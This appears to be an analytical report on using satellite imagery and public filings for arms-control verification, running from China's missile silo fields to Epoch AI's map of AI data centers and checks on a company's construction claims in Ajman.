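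Better evidence came when builders took the shelters down, as they had at more than 40 sites by then. Images of the uncovered sites showed what appeared to be silo hatches on raised mounds, with small buildings beside them and access roads wide enough for missile trucks to turn. At Jilantai, where the work was further along, images from before the shelters went up showed a hole 6 meters wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 meters wide. A later image appeared to show a crew loading a missile. The federation's conclusion that these were silos seems sound, because wind turbines don't need hatches. It conceded that China might still put some turbines between the silos, as there are near some American silos, and warned its readers about confirmation bias.

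Lewis and Eveleth also corrected their own dating of the work at Yumen. They had told people it began after February 2021, but when they rechecked older images, they found construction from March 2020 that they had overlooked. They disclosed the mistake, which would have made China's building program look even faster than it was, in the post that announced the discovery.

### Silence in Beijing, partial confirmation in Washington

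The Chinese Foreign Ministry and the embassy in Washington did not answer questions before the Yumen story ran, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). Lewis and Eveleth link to a condemnation of their work by the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. By November the government had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were silos. Beijing has described reports of a buildup as attempts to "smear and defame China" (Ali, 2025, *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields*). The Edge Singapore reported that when reporters asked about loaded silos in December 2025, a Foreign Ministry spokesman did not address the details and accused the United States of seeking a "pretext" for its own nuclear upgrade.

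American officials did not respond to the first story either, although Korda says that US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, soon validated the findings. According to a *New York Times* story preserved in News Sniffer's *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, spy satellites had likely picked up the work months earlier. In the terms of the repeated game, Washington probably already had a private signal, and a student with access to Planet's images made it public.

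Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, compares the Pentagon's last two annual reports on China's military. In the 2024 report, the Pentagon claimed that China had put missiles in at least some of the new silos. In the 2025 report, released on December 23 of that year and still the newest, it said that more than 100 "likely" held missiles. This was also the first of the reports to give the location and layout of the three silo fields, according to The Washington Times (2025). Outside researchers had published both more than four years earlier.

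Korda's team monitors the silo fields in commercial images and has not found enough evidence to corroborate that missiles have been loaded. He suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications. The public evidence is therefore good for counting silos but poor for counting missiles, which a treaty would be more likely to limit.

The number of missiles could differ a lot from the number of silos. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which ones to attack. Lewis strongly suspected that China was copying this "shell game", because the layout at Yumen resembled the American plan much more than it resembled older Chinese missile bases. Eveleth took no position. The Pentagon's figure of over 100 loaded silos out of 320 doesn't show whether Lewis was right, since China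 may not have finished loading them.

Readers of the same images also disagree about motive. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, many in Washington see a sprint toward parity with the United States. Zhang draws on Chinese sources to argue that, since the 1960s, the size of China's force has instead followed its leaders' views of who the main adversary is. Neither side disputes that the silos exist. Shared images can apparently establish what a rival has built without settling what it intends, and fears about intentions drive much of an arms race.

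### How analysts know what they are looking at

In both episodes the analysts compared something unknown with something they already understood. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015), a report for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, calls the telltale features used in such comparisons "signatures". For example, coal-fired and nuclear power stations both have generator halls, cooling systems and power lines, but only the coal station has large black piles of fuel beside a conveyor. Epoch AI's map of AI data centers depends on the same kind of comparison.

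An analyst can describe a site in detail and still not know what it is for if it matches no known design. The War Zone's *Mysterious rectangle silos emerge at sprawling Chinese missile test base* reports on hardened structures at a Chinese test site whose roofs seem to slide sideways along three rails. The roofs look a little like the covers on older Chinese silos, but the structures' function remains unclear.

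A state can also use a known design to work out what to hide. Iran buried the utility lines at Natanz, disguised the electrical substation as a workshop and hid the vehicle entrance inside a false warehouse. Syria went further with a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. According to Pabian, it built the reactor largely below ground level, buried the pipes and cables, kept visible security to a minimum and added a false front that made the building look like one of the area's Byzantine fortresses. Outside analysts identified the site only after Israel bombed it in September 2007. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

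Al Kibar is the clearest missed detection in this record, even though commercial satellites had been passing over the site for years. Researchers later used image archives to date the start of construction to about late July 2001, by finding the last picture without the building and the first with it. The public images they used were very coarse, some with pixels more than 80 meters wide. Archived images can therefore show that a state lied about when it started building.

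### Mistaken identities

Matching can also produce false alarms. In 2011 the Associated Press reported that IAEA investigators were interested in a factory at Hasakah, in northeastern Syria, because its layout resembled a centrifuge plant design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold to Libya. Pabian recounts how people outside government investigated the factory. The German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger interviewed the chief engineer who had built it, Tamara Patton made a 3D model of it, and blog readers helped find photographs. All the evidence pointed to a cotton-spinning plant. Pabian still thought the original suspicion had justified a closer look, and no inspector had visited when he wrote.

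His Iranian example is more a warning than a recorded mistake, because he names nobody who was misled. The large round concrete foundation of a 30-story cylindrical hotel near the city of Shiraz looked much like an early stage of the heavy water reactor at Arak, which had a circular base about 32 meters across. The location also made a reactor plausible, because Iran had told the IAEA that it would build a small research reactor at Shiraz. Tourists' photographs and a construction website would have quickly shown that the building was a hotel, and older images showed that the site had been an amusement park in 2005.

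Other people did publish mistaken identifications. In 2013 a *Wired* blog reported that a former CIA analyst had found a "mystery complex" in western China, and the story spread until Stefan Geens, a blogger who knew the area, explained that it was an industrial park. In a speech from 2000 that Pabian quotes, the American official David Sandalow recalled that a magazine had printed a picture of a livestock pen as India's 1998 nuclear test site. He worried that such errors could raise tensions between countries in a crisis.

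The corrections drew on first-hand knowledge of the places, from an engineer's interview, a hotel's website and a blogger who had visited the region. Open publication helped because it put the claims in front of people who could refute them, which a classified report would not have done. But the method works best for ordinary buildings in places where people can talk. A secret site has no tourists, and officials who could clear up a misunderstanding may choose to say nothing, as Beijing did about the silos.

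Pabian recommends that analysts label every conclusion "suspect" (low confidence), "possible" (medium) or "probable" (higher). Readers take an unlabeled claim as certain. The Federation of American Scientists followed this practice with the silos and kept writing "apparent" and "suspected" even as its confidence grew. News headlines usually drop these words, so the public signal tends to overstate the analysts' confidence.

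### A tunnel network and 3,000 warheads

In November 2011 the *Washington Post* described a study of China's military tunnels by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown University, and a group of his students. Over about three years they had collected satellite images, translated military documents, read Chinese blogs and used a television drama about missile troops. China's military had announced in 2009 that it had about 5,000 kilometers of tunnels. The study suggested that a network of that size might hide as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most outside estimates were in the low hundreds.

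Specialists accepted that the tunnels existed but disputed the warhead count. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the high counts among Karber's sources to a 1995 post on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, which later Chinese writers had repeated. Kristensen objected that China had never made enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for so many weapons. Karber replied that nobody outside China, including him, knew how many warheads it had.

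Later estimates make 3,000 look very implausible. The Pentagon, which has access to classified intelligence, put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gives 620, according to Choi (2026) in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, but Kristensen and Korda also contribute to the institute's figures, so the two estimates are not fully independent. All these estimates follow a buildup that, by Zhang's account, has more than doubled the arsenal since 2019. If the tunnel study was right, China must have secretly dismantled most of its warheads before the buildup began.

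The study was weakest where it used the length of the tunnels to infer what might be in them. Tunnels also protect a small force by making it hard to find, so their length gives almost no information about the number of warheads. Estimating that number from the production of plutonium and enriched uranium is more reliable, because each warhead needs a certain amount of one or the other and the plants that make them are large and hard to conceal.

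Counting can be very accurate when there are enough documents. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert Norris used budget papers, treaty data, records released on request and satellite images to estimate the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads. Just before they published, the Obama administration declassified the true number, 5,113. This is only one success, and the United States publishes far more about its weapons than China does, so it shouldn't inspire the same confidence in estimates for China.

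Korda reports that diplomats find such estimates useful because they can discuss them with foreign counterparts without revealing secrets. An estimate doesn't have to be exact for this purpose, as long as both sides are willing to start from it.

### How inspectors use the same images

The IAEA has had its own unit for analyzing satellite images since 2001. According to Pabian, it uses commercial images to plan inspections, check the activities states have declared, and look for undeclared ones. The unit also combines different kinds of images. In one published example, it set an optical image beside a radar image of the same site, and the radar image showed the metal perimeter fence much more clearly.

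Satellite images are most useful to the agency when it can compare them with a state's own declarations. Under Iran's old rules, a large unexplained building at Natanz did not prove a violation, because Iran did not have to declare it until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In February 2003 Iran agreed to report any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. After that, an image of an undeclared plant's foundations would have been evidence of a violation. An agreement on data centers could similarly make images more informative by requiring each side to declare its sites before breaking ground.

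Commercial images also make the IAEA less dependent on the governments that give it tips. According to Hibbs, agency staff checked the American coordinates for Natanz and Arak against commercial photographs. When the agency's director asked Iran about the two sites that September, he could cite press reports instead of secret American intelligence. The agency relies on images even more in North Korea, which has admitted no inspectors since 2009. Ulrich and colleagues note that its 2018 report on the country cited satellite images and other open sources. Outside analysts could see much less of Iran in 2026, when companies withheld new images of the Middle East.

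Inspectors can answer some questions only by visiting a site. In early 2003 the IAEA asked about a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, which the exile group had named as a front for Natanz. Iran admitted to making centrifuge parts there but denied having used any nuclear material. From above, it looked like an ordinary workshop in a large city. Inspectors wanted to take swabs, which can pick up tiny traces of uranium, and Iran at first refused. It did not let them into the entire workshop until May.

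### Tearline and the independence of analysts

Rival states may also ask who pays for an analysis. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the American military and intelligence services, sponsors unclassified reports by universities and nonprofits through its Tearline Project, according to its *2025 Yearbook* (2025). Contributors in 2025 included Yale, Middlebury College and 38 North. A board of reviewers from the agency and the armed services reads every article before publication. The agency says that it has no editorial control and that its reviewers comment only on method, grammar and clarity. It has deferred to an author on at least one small point, the use of "Myanmar" instead of "Burma", according to a note in an article on air attacks.

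The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects. Tearline reports are supposed to cover topics of value to the agency and the federal government. Seven of the nine articles from 2025 deal with Russia, North Korea, or China and Chinese-owned companies, and the other two with Syria and Myanmar. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* uses the depth of bedrock, the slope of the land, ground cover and the distance to railways at the three known fields to suggest where China might build the next one. Even if every article is accurate, readers would learn far more about America's rivals than about America. Such one-sided evidence could not support cooperation on its own.

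Tearline is the most formal of these ties, but not the only one. An Air Force institute reported the third silo field, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington formed a research partnership in 2018 with the agency that runs Tearline, and Lewis sat on a State Department advisory board from 2022 to 2025. The silos are real, but these ties give Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the next finding, especially if it rests on an analyst's judgment rather than on something plainly visible, such as a silo hatch.

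One answer is to bring in people from the other side. The Federation of American Scientists trains newcomers in open-source nuclear analysis, and its June 2026 course in Montreal included participants from China. Another answer is to publish methods that a skeptic can repeat. A Tearline article from November 2025 counts large ships near the North Korean port of Nampo in 494 free radar images, using a short program that researchers can run for free on Google's servers. The author checked 52 of the images by hand and found that the program was off by 0.81 ships on average. An analyst in Beijing who distrusts the sponsor can download the same European images and repeat the count.

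## Epoch AI's public map of AI data centers

Companies announce AI data centers to investors and need local permission to build them, so people who map them usually start with a name and a county, whereas the analysts who found China's missile silos had to search deserts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) opened its map to the public on November 4, 2025, with 13 large American sites. A year later, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electric power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts. Owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it had just overtaken Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which still led Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* on November 6.

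For each site, the map gives a timeline of power, computing capacity and cost. Some of these figures come almost directly from an image or a legal filing, while others depend on several assumptions in a row. A government that wanted to rely on the map would need to know which are which.

### Finding, recognizing and dating a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media, other firms' databases and its own older list of computer clusters. An announcement may name only a county, so the researchers have to find the building. When they read about Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched a wide view of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the large buildings there and compared them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. If published images don't show the site, they use AI tools to search for permits and other documents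 that might give an address. They find some sites by accident, such as the new Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

Once the researchers have used the cooling units, generators and substation to rule out a warehouse, they have to identify the kind of cooling. At the campus Crusoe built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, the rows of rectangular boxes beside the buildings, each with 24 small fans, are air-cooled chillers. Google's sites in Nebraska have cooling towers, which evaporate water and have a few very large fans.

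Images can show when each stage of construction happened, up to the arrival of the cooling equipment, but it is harder to tell when the computers start running. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* uses vapor from the cooling towers as the sign, and counts one building as operational in January 2023 and the next in February 2024. At another site, Epoch AI saw vapor from five of the seven towers at each of two buildings and concluded that both were close to full capacity.

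The Abilene data center has a closed cooling loop that evaporates no water, so satellite images show no vapor. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* relies instead on the vehicles and equipment around each building. In an image from September 26, 2025, many cars were neatly parked at Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. The researchers judged that only Building 1 was fully operational.

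Buildings 3 and 4 show how this can go wrong. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), a filing for Building 3, gave a completion date of March 21, 2026. A satellite image from three days after that date showed a building that looked complete. The researchers had estimated that operation would start around April 1. But on April 22, Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, enough for only Buildings 1 and 2. The researchers then moved the date to late May, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The image and the filing agreed, but both described the building, not the computers inside it.

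### Permits, tax agreements and grid forecasts

American data centers leave a long paper trail. An application for an air quality permit describes the generators, giving the size of a turbine more exactly than a satellite image would, and may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. One Texas Commission on Environmental Quality notice for Abilene covers five gas turbines of 34.1 megawatts each and would let them burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year.

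These documents can be hard to find by company name. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's draft *Federal Operating Permit* for the same campus calls it the Longhorn Data Center and lists the permit holder as the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Neither name includes OpenAI, Oracle or Crusoe. But the permit gives the latitude and longitude to within about 30 meters, so an analyst can match the permit to an image.

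A permit can also cover much less than the company plans to build, so an analyst should probably treat a first permit as a minimum. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) reports that Abilene's developers got approval for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators through minor permits, which require no public notice. A year later they applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines, and they also want 18 more generators. At least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits since 2024. More than half estimated emissions just below the level that would have triggered a fuller review, including one at 249.1 tons a year against a limit of 250.

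All these filings were legally open, so Floodlight's reporters could count them. Yet a woman who lives about 500 yards from the Abilene power plant learned of the plan for 41 more turbines from the reporters. Here too, information can be available to everyone without being common knowledge, although foreign intelligence services read more diligently than most neighbors do.

The total capacity of a data center's backup generators often equals its peak demand and can be used to estimate it, but this method would underestimate demand at Abilene. Crusoe says that the gas turbines there are for backup, and the gas plant has a capacity of 360 megawatts, while the company describes the campus as a 1.2-gigawatt project. Even with the diesel generators, at the usual two or three megawatts each, backup capacity would be less than half of that total. Epoch AI finds that backup well below peak demand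 is increasingly common at the largest AI sites, presumably because an AI company can pause a training run in a power cut more easily than a bank can pause its payments. Counting turbines as backup can also lead to an overestimate, since some sites, including Colossus 2, run on their own gas turbines rather than keeping them only for emergencies.

Counties that offer tax breaks sometimes require a company to state what it will build. The Texas Spur's *$20.5M tax abatement paves way for Galaxy growth in Dickens County* quotes an agreement that puts the gross power capacity of one phase of a site at 200 megawatts. An agreement in Haskell County, Texas, lists servers, racks, backup generators and power equipment among the property that qualifies for the tax break. This list confirms the site's purpose but gives little indication of its size. Companies can also stop volunteering details. Earlier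 filings for Crusoe's Goodnight project in the Texas Panhandle described two phases totaling just over 1,000 megawatts. After Crusoe agreed to sell the project to Google, amended filings left out further information about the plans, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*.

Grid operators publish the demand they expect from large new customers. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest and part of the South, planned for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the first two buildings of the company's Fairwater campus there will have 737 megawatts of IT power in February 2027, or around 880 with cooling, and notes that this estimate is not fully consistent with MISO's figure.

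The grid figure is probably the weaker one. MISO (2026) labels its data on new large loads preliminary because member utilities report them before any studies or approvals. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2024 MPSC Presentation* adds that MISO's own forecast assumes 40 percent attrition among announced data centers, to allow for delays and other uncertainty. A load report is therefore useful mainly as a sign that a large new load is coming to a particular town.

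### From fans to chips

Documents rarely give a site's computing capacity, so the researchers estimate it from the power supply, which they often estimate from the cooling equipment. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors.

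Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Four formulas then lead from cooling to computing:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

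Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is a data center's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Its default value is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very large and efficient data centers, and 1.4 for others. Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead (1.14) covers computing equipment outside those servers. An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

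If the researchers know the number of chips, they can run the third formula backward to get IT power. They trust this method more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose chip counts. More often, the researchers don't even know the type of chip, so they assume the owner installed whatever chips it was buying about three months before the building opened.

Because of that assumption, the map is much better evidence of electric power than of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each of the first three buildings at 79 megawatts of IT power. But it lists the first, which opened in April 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened in mid-2026, at 111,000. The third has more computing because newer chips do more work per watt. Since the buildings draw the same power, an image of the cooling towers wouldn't show this difference, or show whether Google had replaced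 the chips in the oldest building with new ones.

The cost figures contain no separate evidence, because the researchers get them by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt.

### Abilene, from megawatts to chips

Abilene is the best site for following a complete estimate because so many sources cover it. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The table shows the steps from that figure to a chip count.

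| Quantity | Assumption | Value for one building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total power | the researchers' choice among six sources | 147 MW |
| IT power | peak PUE of 1.4 | 105 MW |
| Power per chip, with its share of other equipment | a B200 chip at its 1,200-watt maximum, times 1.74 for server and IT overhead | 2,088 W |
| Chips | the building is full and has only B200s | about 50,300 |
| Computing capacity | 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second per chip | about 127,000 H100-equivalents |

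The same assumptions would give about 47,600 chips if the true total were 139 megawatts, and about 65,000 if it were 190 megawatts. The count also depends on the peak PUE. *Powering progress* (Chan, 2025), a company summary by Crusoe's head of sustainability, gives a target PUE of 1.2 to 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the count to about 54,000, though the target is an average over time, which is normally a little lower than the peak.

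Judging by Crusoe's own numbers, the estimate seems close. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) reports that each building can operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". This can't be literally true, because an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips and 50,000 racks would need several gigawatts. A GB200 is a module with two B200 chips, so the phrase could also mean 100,000 chips. The researchers take it to mean 50,000 single chips, as they think industry sources usually do. Their reading fits the power supply, which the same article puts at just over 200 megawatts for the first two buildings together. That is about enough for 50,000 chips in each building, but not for 100,000.

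In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with a total of 618 megawatts, or 103 per building. The researchers had been using about 105 megawatts per building and cut their figure by 2 percent. The close agreement mostly shows that the companies' statements are consistent with each other and with what has been built. It is not an independent test of satellite methods, because the researchers had already used a report from Crusoe that gave Abilene's power capacity and number of chips.

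The current total of 824 megawatts is also uncertain. Epoch AI counts the last two buildings, a quarter of the site's listed capacity, as operational from November 1 without any confirmation. It estimated that date by comparing Building 8 in March with Building 3 in September 2025, when Building 3 looked about as far along. Epoch AI thought Building 3 had needed another seven months from that point, so it added seven months for Building 8. Its timeline now has Building 3 opening in late May, which makes the interval eight months.

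### How accurate the estimates are

The best-known check on the cooling model comes from Google's site in Omaha. One building there has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model calculates their cooling capacity as 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 211.7 megawatts of cooling, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

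The Omaha match tests only how well cooling capacity can be estimated from fans. Epoch AI lists 79 megawatts of IT power for that building, so the towers could apparently remove more than twice the heat that its computers produce. Google may want spare towers for hot days and repairs. An analyst who divided the cooling capacity by a small overhead, as the standard formula does, would have greatly overestimated the number of chips in the building.

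In the two cases where Epoch AI learned a site's true cooling capacity, the model was nearly perfect. In other cases, where Epoch AI had only a reference value such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A fair test would need sites that were not used in the tuning. The specifications also allow a unit's real capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

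A more cautious figure for IT power estimates in general is that they should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site listed at 100 megawatts, the true value would probably be between 71 and 140 megawatts, but about one site in five would fall outside its range.

The worst reported error came from misidentifying equipment. The researchers mistook the large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They knew this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which use no evaporation and remove much less heat per fan. Epoch AI now puts the building at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the first estimate. If the estimate had been only 50 percent too high, the researchers might well have missed the mistake and published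 it.

What would this accuracy be worth in an agreement? Suppose that two states capped each data center at 500 megawatts of IT power and had one estimate a year for each site. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve in proportional terms, with 80 percent of estimates within a factor of 1.4. A site exactly at the cap would then produce an estimate above 700 megawatts one year in ten. If the states treated only estimates above 700 as violations, they would get these detection rates:

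| True IT power | Chance of an estimate above 700 MW |
| --- | --- |
| 500 MW (at the cap) | 10% |
| 535 MW | 15% |
| 600 MW | 28% |
| 750 MW | 60% |
| 1,000 MW | 91% |

In the two-state game, with the same 10 percent false alarm rate, even fairly impatient states could cooperate if the alarm caught 60 percent of violations. If it caught only 15 percent, no amount of patience was enough. So estimates this accurate could support a cap against sites that exceed it by half, but not against small overruns. If the errors were independent, a state with ten sites exactly at the cap would also set off at least one false alarm in about two years out of three. Good documents and a duty to declare each site's cooling equipment would reduce the errors.

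Epoch AI's forecasts have been less accurate than its descriptions of what has already been built. At launch, it named five sites likely to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in 2026. The right-hand column compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power, taken from its site table and map and converted to total power using the usual peak PUE values.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimates |
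| --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | by June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | not by the end of November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | not by the end of November |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five were late. Builders usually miss their schedules, and the forecasts relied partly on those schedules. Between rivals, this kind of error is worse than random error because each side would keep overestimating the other's progress.

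### How much of the world the map covers

At launch, the map covered about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, which Epoch AI rounded to 15 percent. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent, with 86 sites. Epoch AI's estimate for December 3 is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The map had gained 13 sites since September, but coverage rose by only 2 percentage points because the world's supply of chips was also growing.

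The interval is wide partly because the researchers have to estimate world capacity from chip sales, so the total is uncertain as well as the sites. It would be far too wide for an agreement that limited each country's total computing, because the map might be missing anywhere from a fifth to more than two thirds of the world's capacity.

The map leaves out some capacity that would not be hard to find. The researchers mostly exclude data centers that opened before 2024 and American sites that will have less than about 100 megawatts of IT power when finished. They use a lower threshold abroad so that the map is less weighted toward the United States. Smaller sites get less news coverage and are easier to overlook, and Epoch AI warns that together they could hold a significant share of AI computing. A limit that applied only to large sites would therefore be easier to monitor, but it would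 give companies a reason to build small ones.

Amazon's standard buildings are easy to see but have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model, the researchers' most distinctive tool, is of little use on them. The researchers need documents or chip data instead. This gap matters for now because Amazon owns the second-largest site on the map, but they expect the design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

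Analysts also have to choose where a site's boundary lies. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking by SemiAnalysis in which Google leads with two clusters, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio. Each combines several campuses, and the Omaha cluster extends into Iowa. Epoch AI's map generally groups buildings only if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart, and it lists Google's Omaha site at 237 megawatts, far down the ranking. Both methods are reasonable, since fast links can let separate campuses work on one AI model, but two governments using different rules would disagree about which sites broke a cap.

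The hardest thing to learn is who uses the computers. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms, and several customers may share one building. The map marks many of the users it names as "likely" or "speculative". Sites also rarely run at full capacity, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of it. So the map can show that a company has enough power at a site to train a very large model, but not whether anyone is doing so.

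### Open data and public corrections

Many of the map's entries link to the permit or filing behind them and to the researchers' calculations. A reader who doubts a particular step, such as the peak PUE for Abilene, can therefore see how much changing it would change the result. Readers of a leaked intelligence estimate normally can't do this because they see only the conclusion.

Outsiders can also repeat the counting. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports 119 air-cooled chillers at the Memphis site on August 22, 2025, and estimates about 200 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 121 chillers as of September 8 and the same 200 megawatts. The two groups have different customers and used different images, so their nearly identical counts are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on who does the counting.

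The researchers publish their corrections and other revisions, some of which are large. In April 2026 they cut the planned capacity of Meta's Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, because they had mistakenly included five ordinary data centers and a tent that was not for AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log with 404 entries by early November, shows that on October 30 they named Meta as the speculative owner of a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and changed the chips they expected there. The site's projected computing capacity fell by 39 percent.

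These corrections seem a better reason to trust the map than to doubt it, since a propagandist would have little reason to disclose an error of a factor of four, as the researchers did with Fairwater. A rival government could still cite them as proof that the map is unreliable. Because the map is revised often, an agreement that cited it would also have to specify which day's version counted. Otherwise, a government could be in violation because a researcher in another country had changed a guess about chips.

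The openness also has limits. The correction to Prometheus came from an industry expert whom Epoch AI does not name, so nobody else can check it. Readers can look at the sharp images on the website but generally have to buy the original files. The corrections to Abilene came from Oracle, which had its own reasons for speaking to investors and could have said less.

Most of the evidence also comes from the United States. The country has most of the sites on the map, including 15 in Texas, and its permit databases, tax agreements and investor calls supply much of the detail. The map is free to download, but it is more useful to an official in Beijing studying the United States than to one in Washington studying China, because it shows fewer Chinese sites and the documents behind them are much less detailed.

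## Checking company claims in Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images can also help check whether a company's announcement was true. Krawec's 2026 guide for the Federation of American Scientists tries this at a data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and at Colossus, xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) site in Memphis, Tennessee. Khazna appears to have exaggerated its progress and faced no consequences. In Memphis, pictures of gas turbines contributed to a dispute over air permits that spread to Mississippi and reached a federal court there in 2026.

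### Steel in Ajman

Khazna announced the Ajman project at a Dubai trade fair in October 2024. According to Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024), the company planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each, had broken ground and expected to finish in 15 months. The table compares Khazna's claims with the images in Krawec's guide.

| Date | Khazna's claim | What the image shows |
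| --- | --- | --- |
| May 3, 2024 | | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | | The outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground |
| October 15, 2024 | Ground broken, opening by the third quarter of 2025 | |
| April 3, 2025 | | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| April 21, 2025 | Steel structures complete, first phase due in December 2026 | |
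| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| August 22, 2025 | | A metal frame close to completion, with the eastern end still bare |
| November 13, 2025 | | Significant progress on the roof |

The claim about breaking ground was accurate. The October 14 image came from Sentinel-2, whose images are free, and a sharper image from a month later shows that the dark strip was the start of a road. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* (2024) also reported that the contractor, Laing O'Rourke, had started work.

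Khazna's claim that the steel structures were "now complete", as reproduced by TechAfrica News, looks wrong. Krawec argues that this was impossible because large parts of the foundations were missing on April 3. That image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so there is a small chance that the work was finished in between. The May and June images make this less likely, because the foundations still seem to have been in progress five to seven weeks after the announcement.

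Krawec allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Perhaps the claim covered only the first phase, since the same sentence gives a completion date for "the initial project phase" and the unfinished ground was at the eastern end. Khazna may also have been counting steel that had been made but not yet put up. The images can't settle this, because they can disprove a claim only if its meaning is clear. The announcement also pushed the opening back by more than a year, which would be odd if Khazna were trying to hide a delay.

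The new date of December 2026 was more realistic. Krawec puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, and the new date is 26 months after the first announcement. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* lists the site as still under construction, with partial operation expected by then. A similar claim would have been harder to check in 2026 because satellite imagery companies withheld new images of much of the Middle East.

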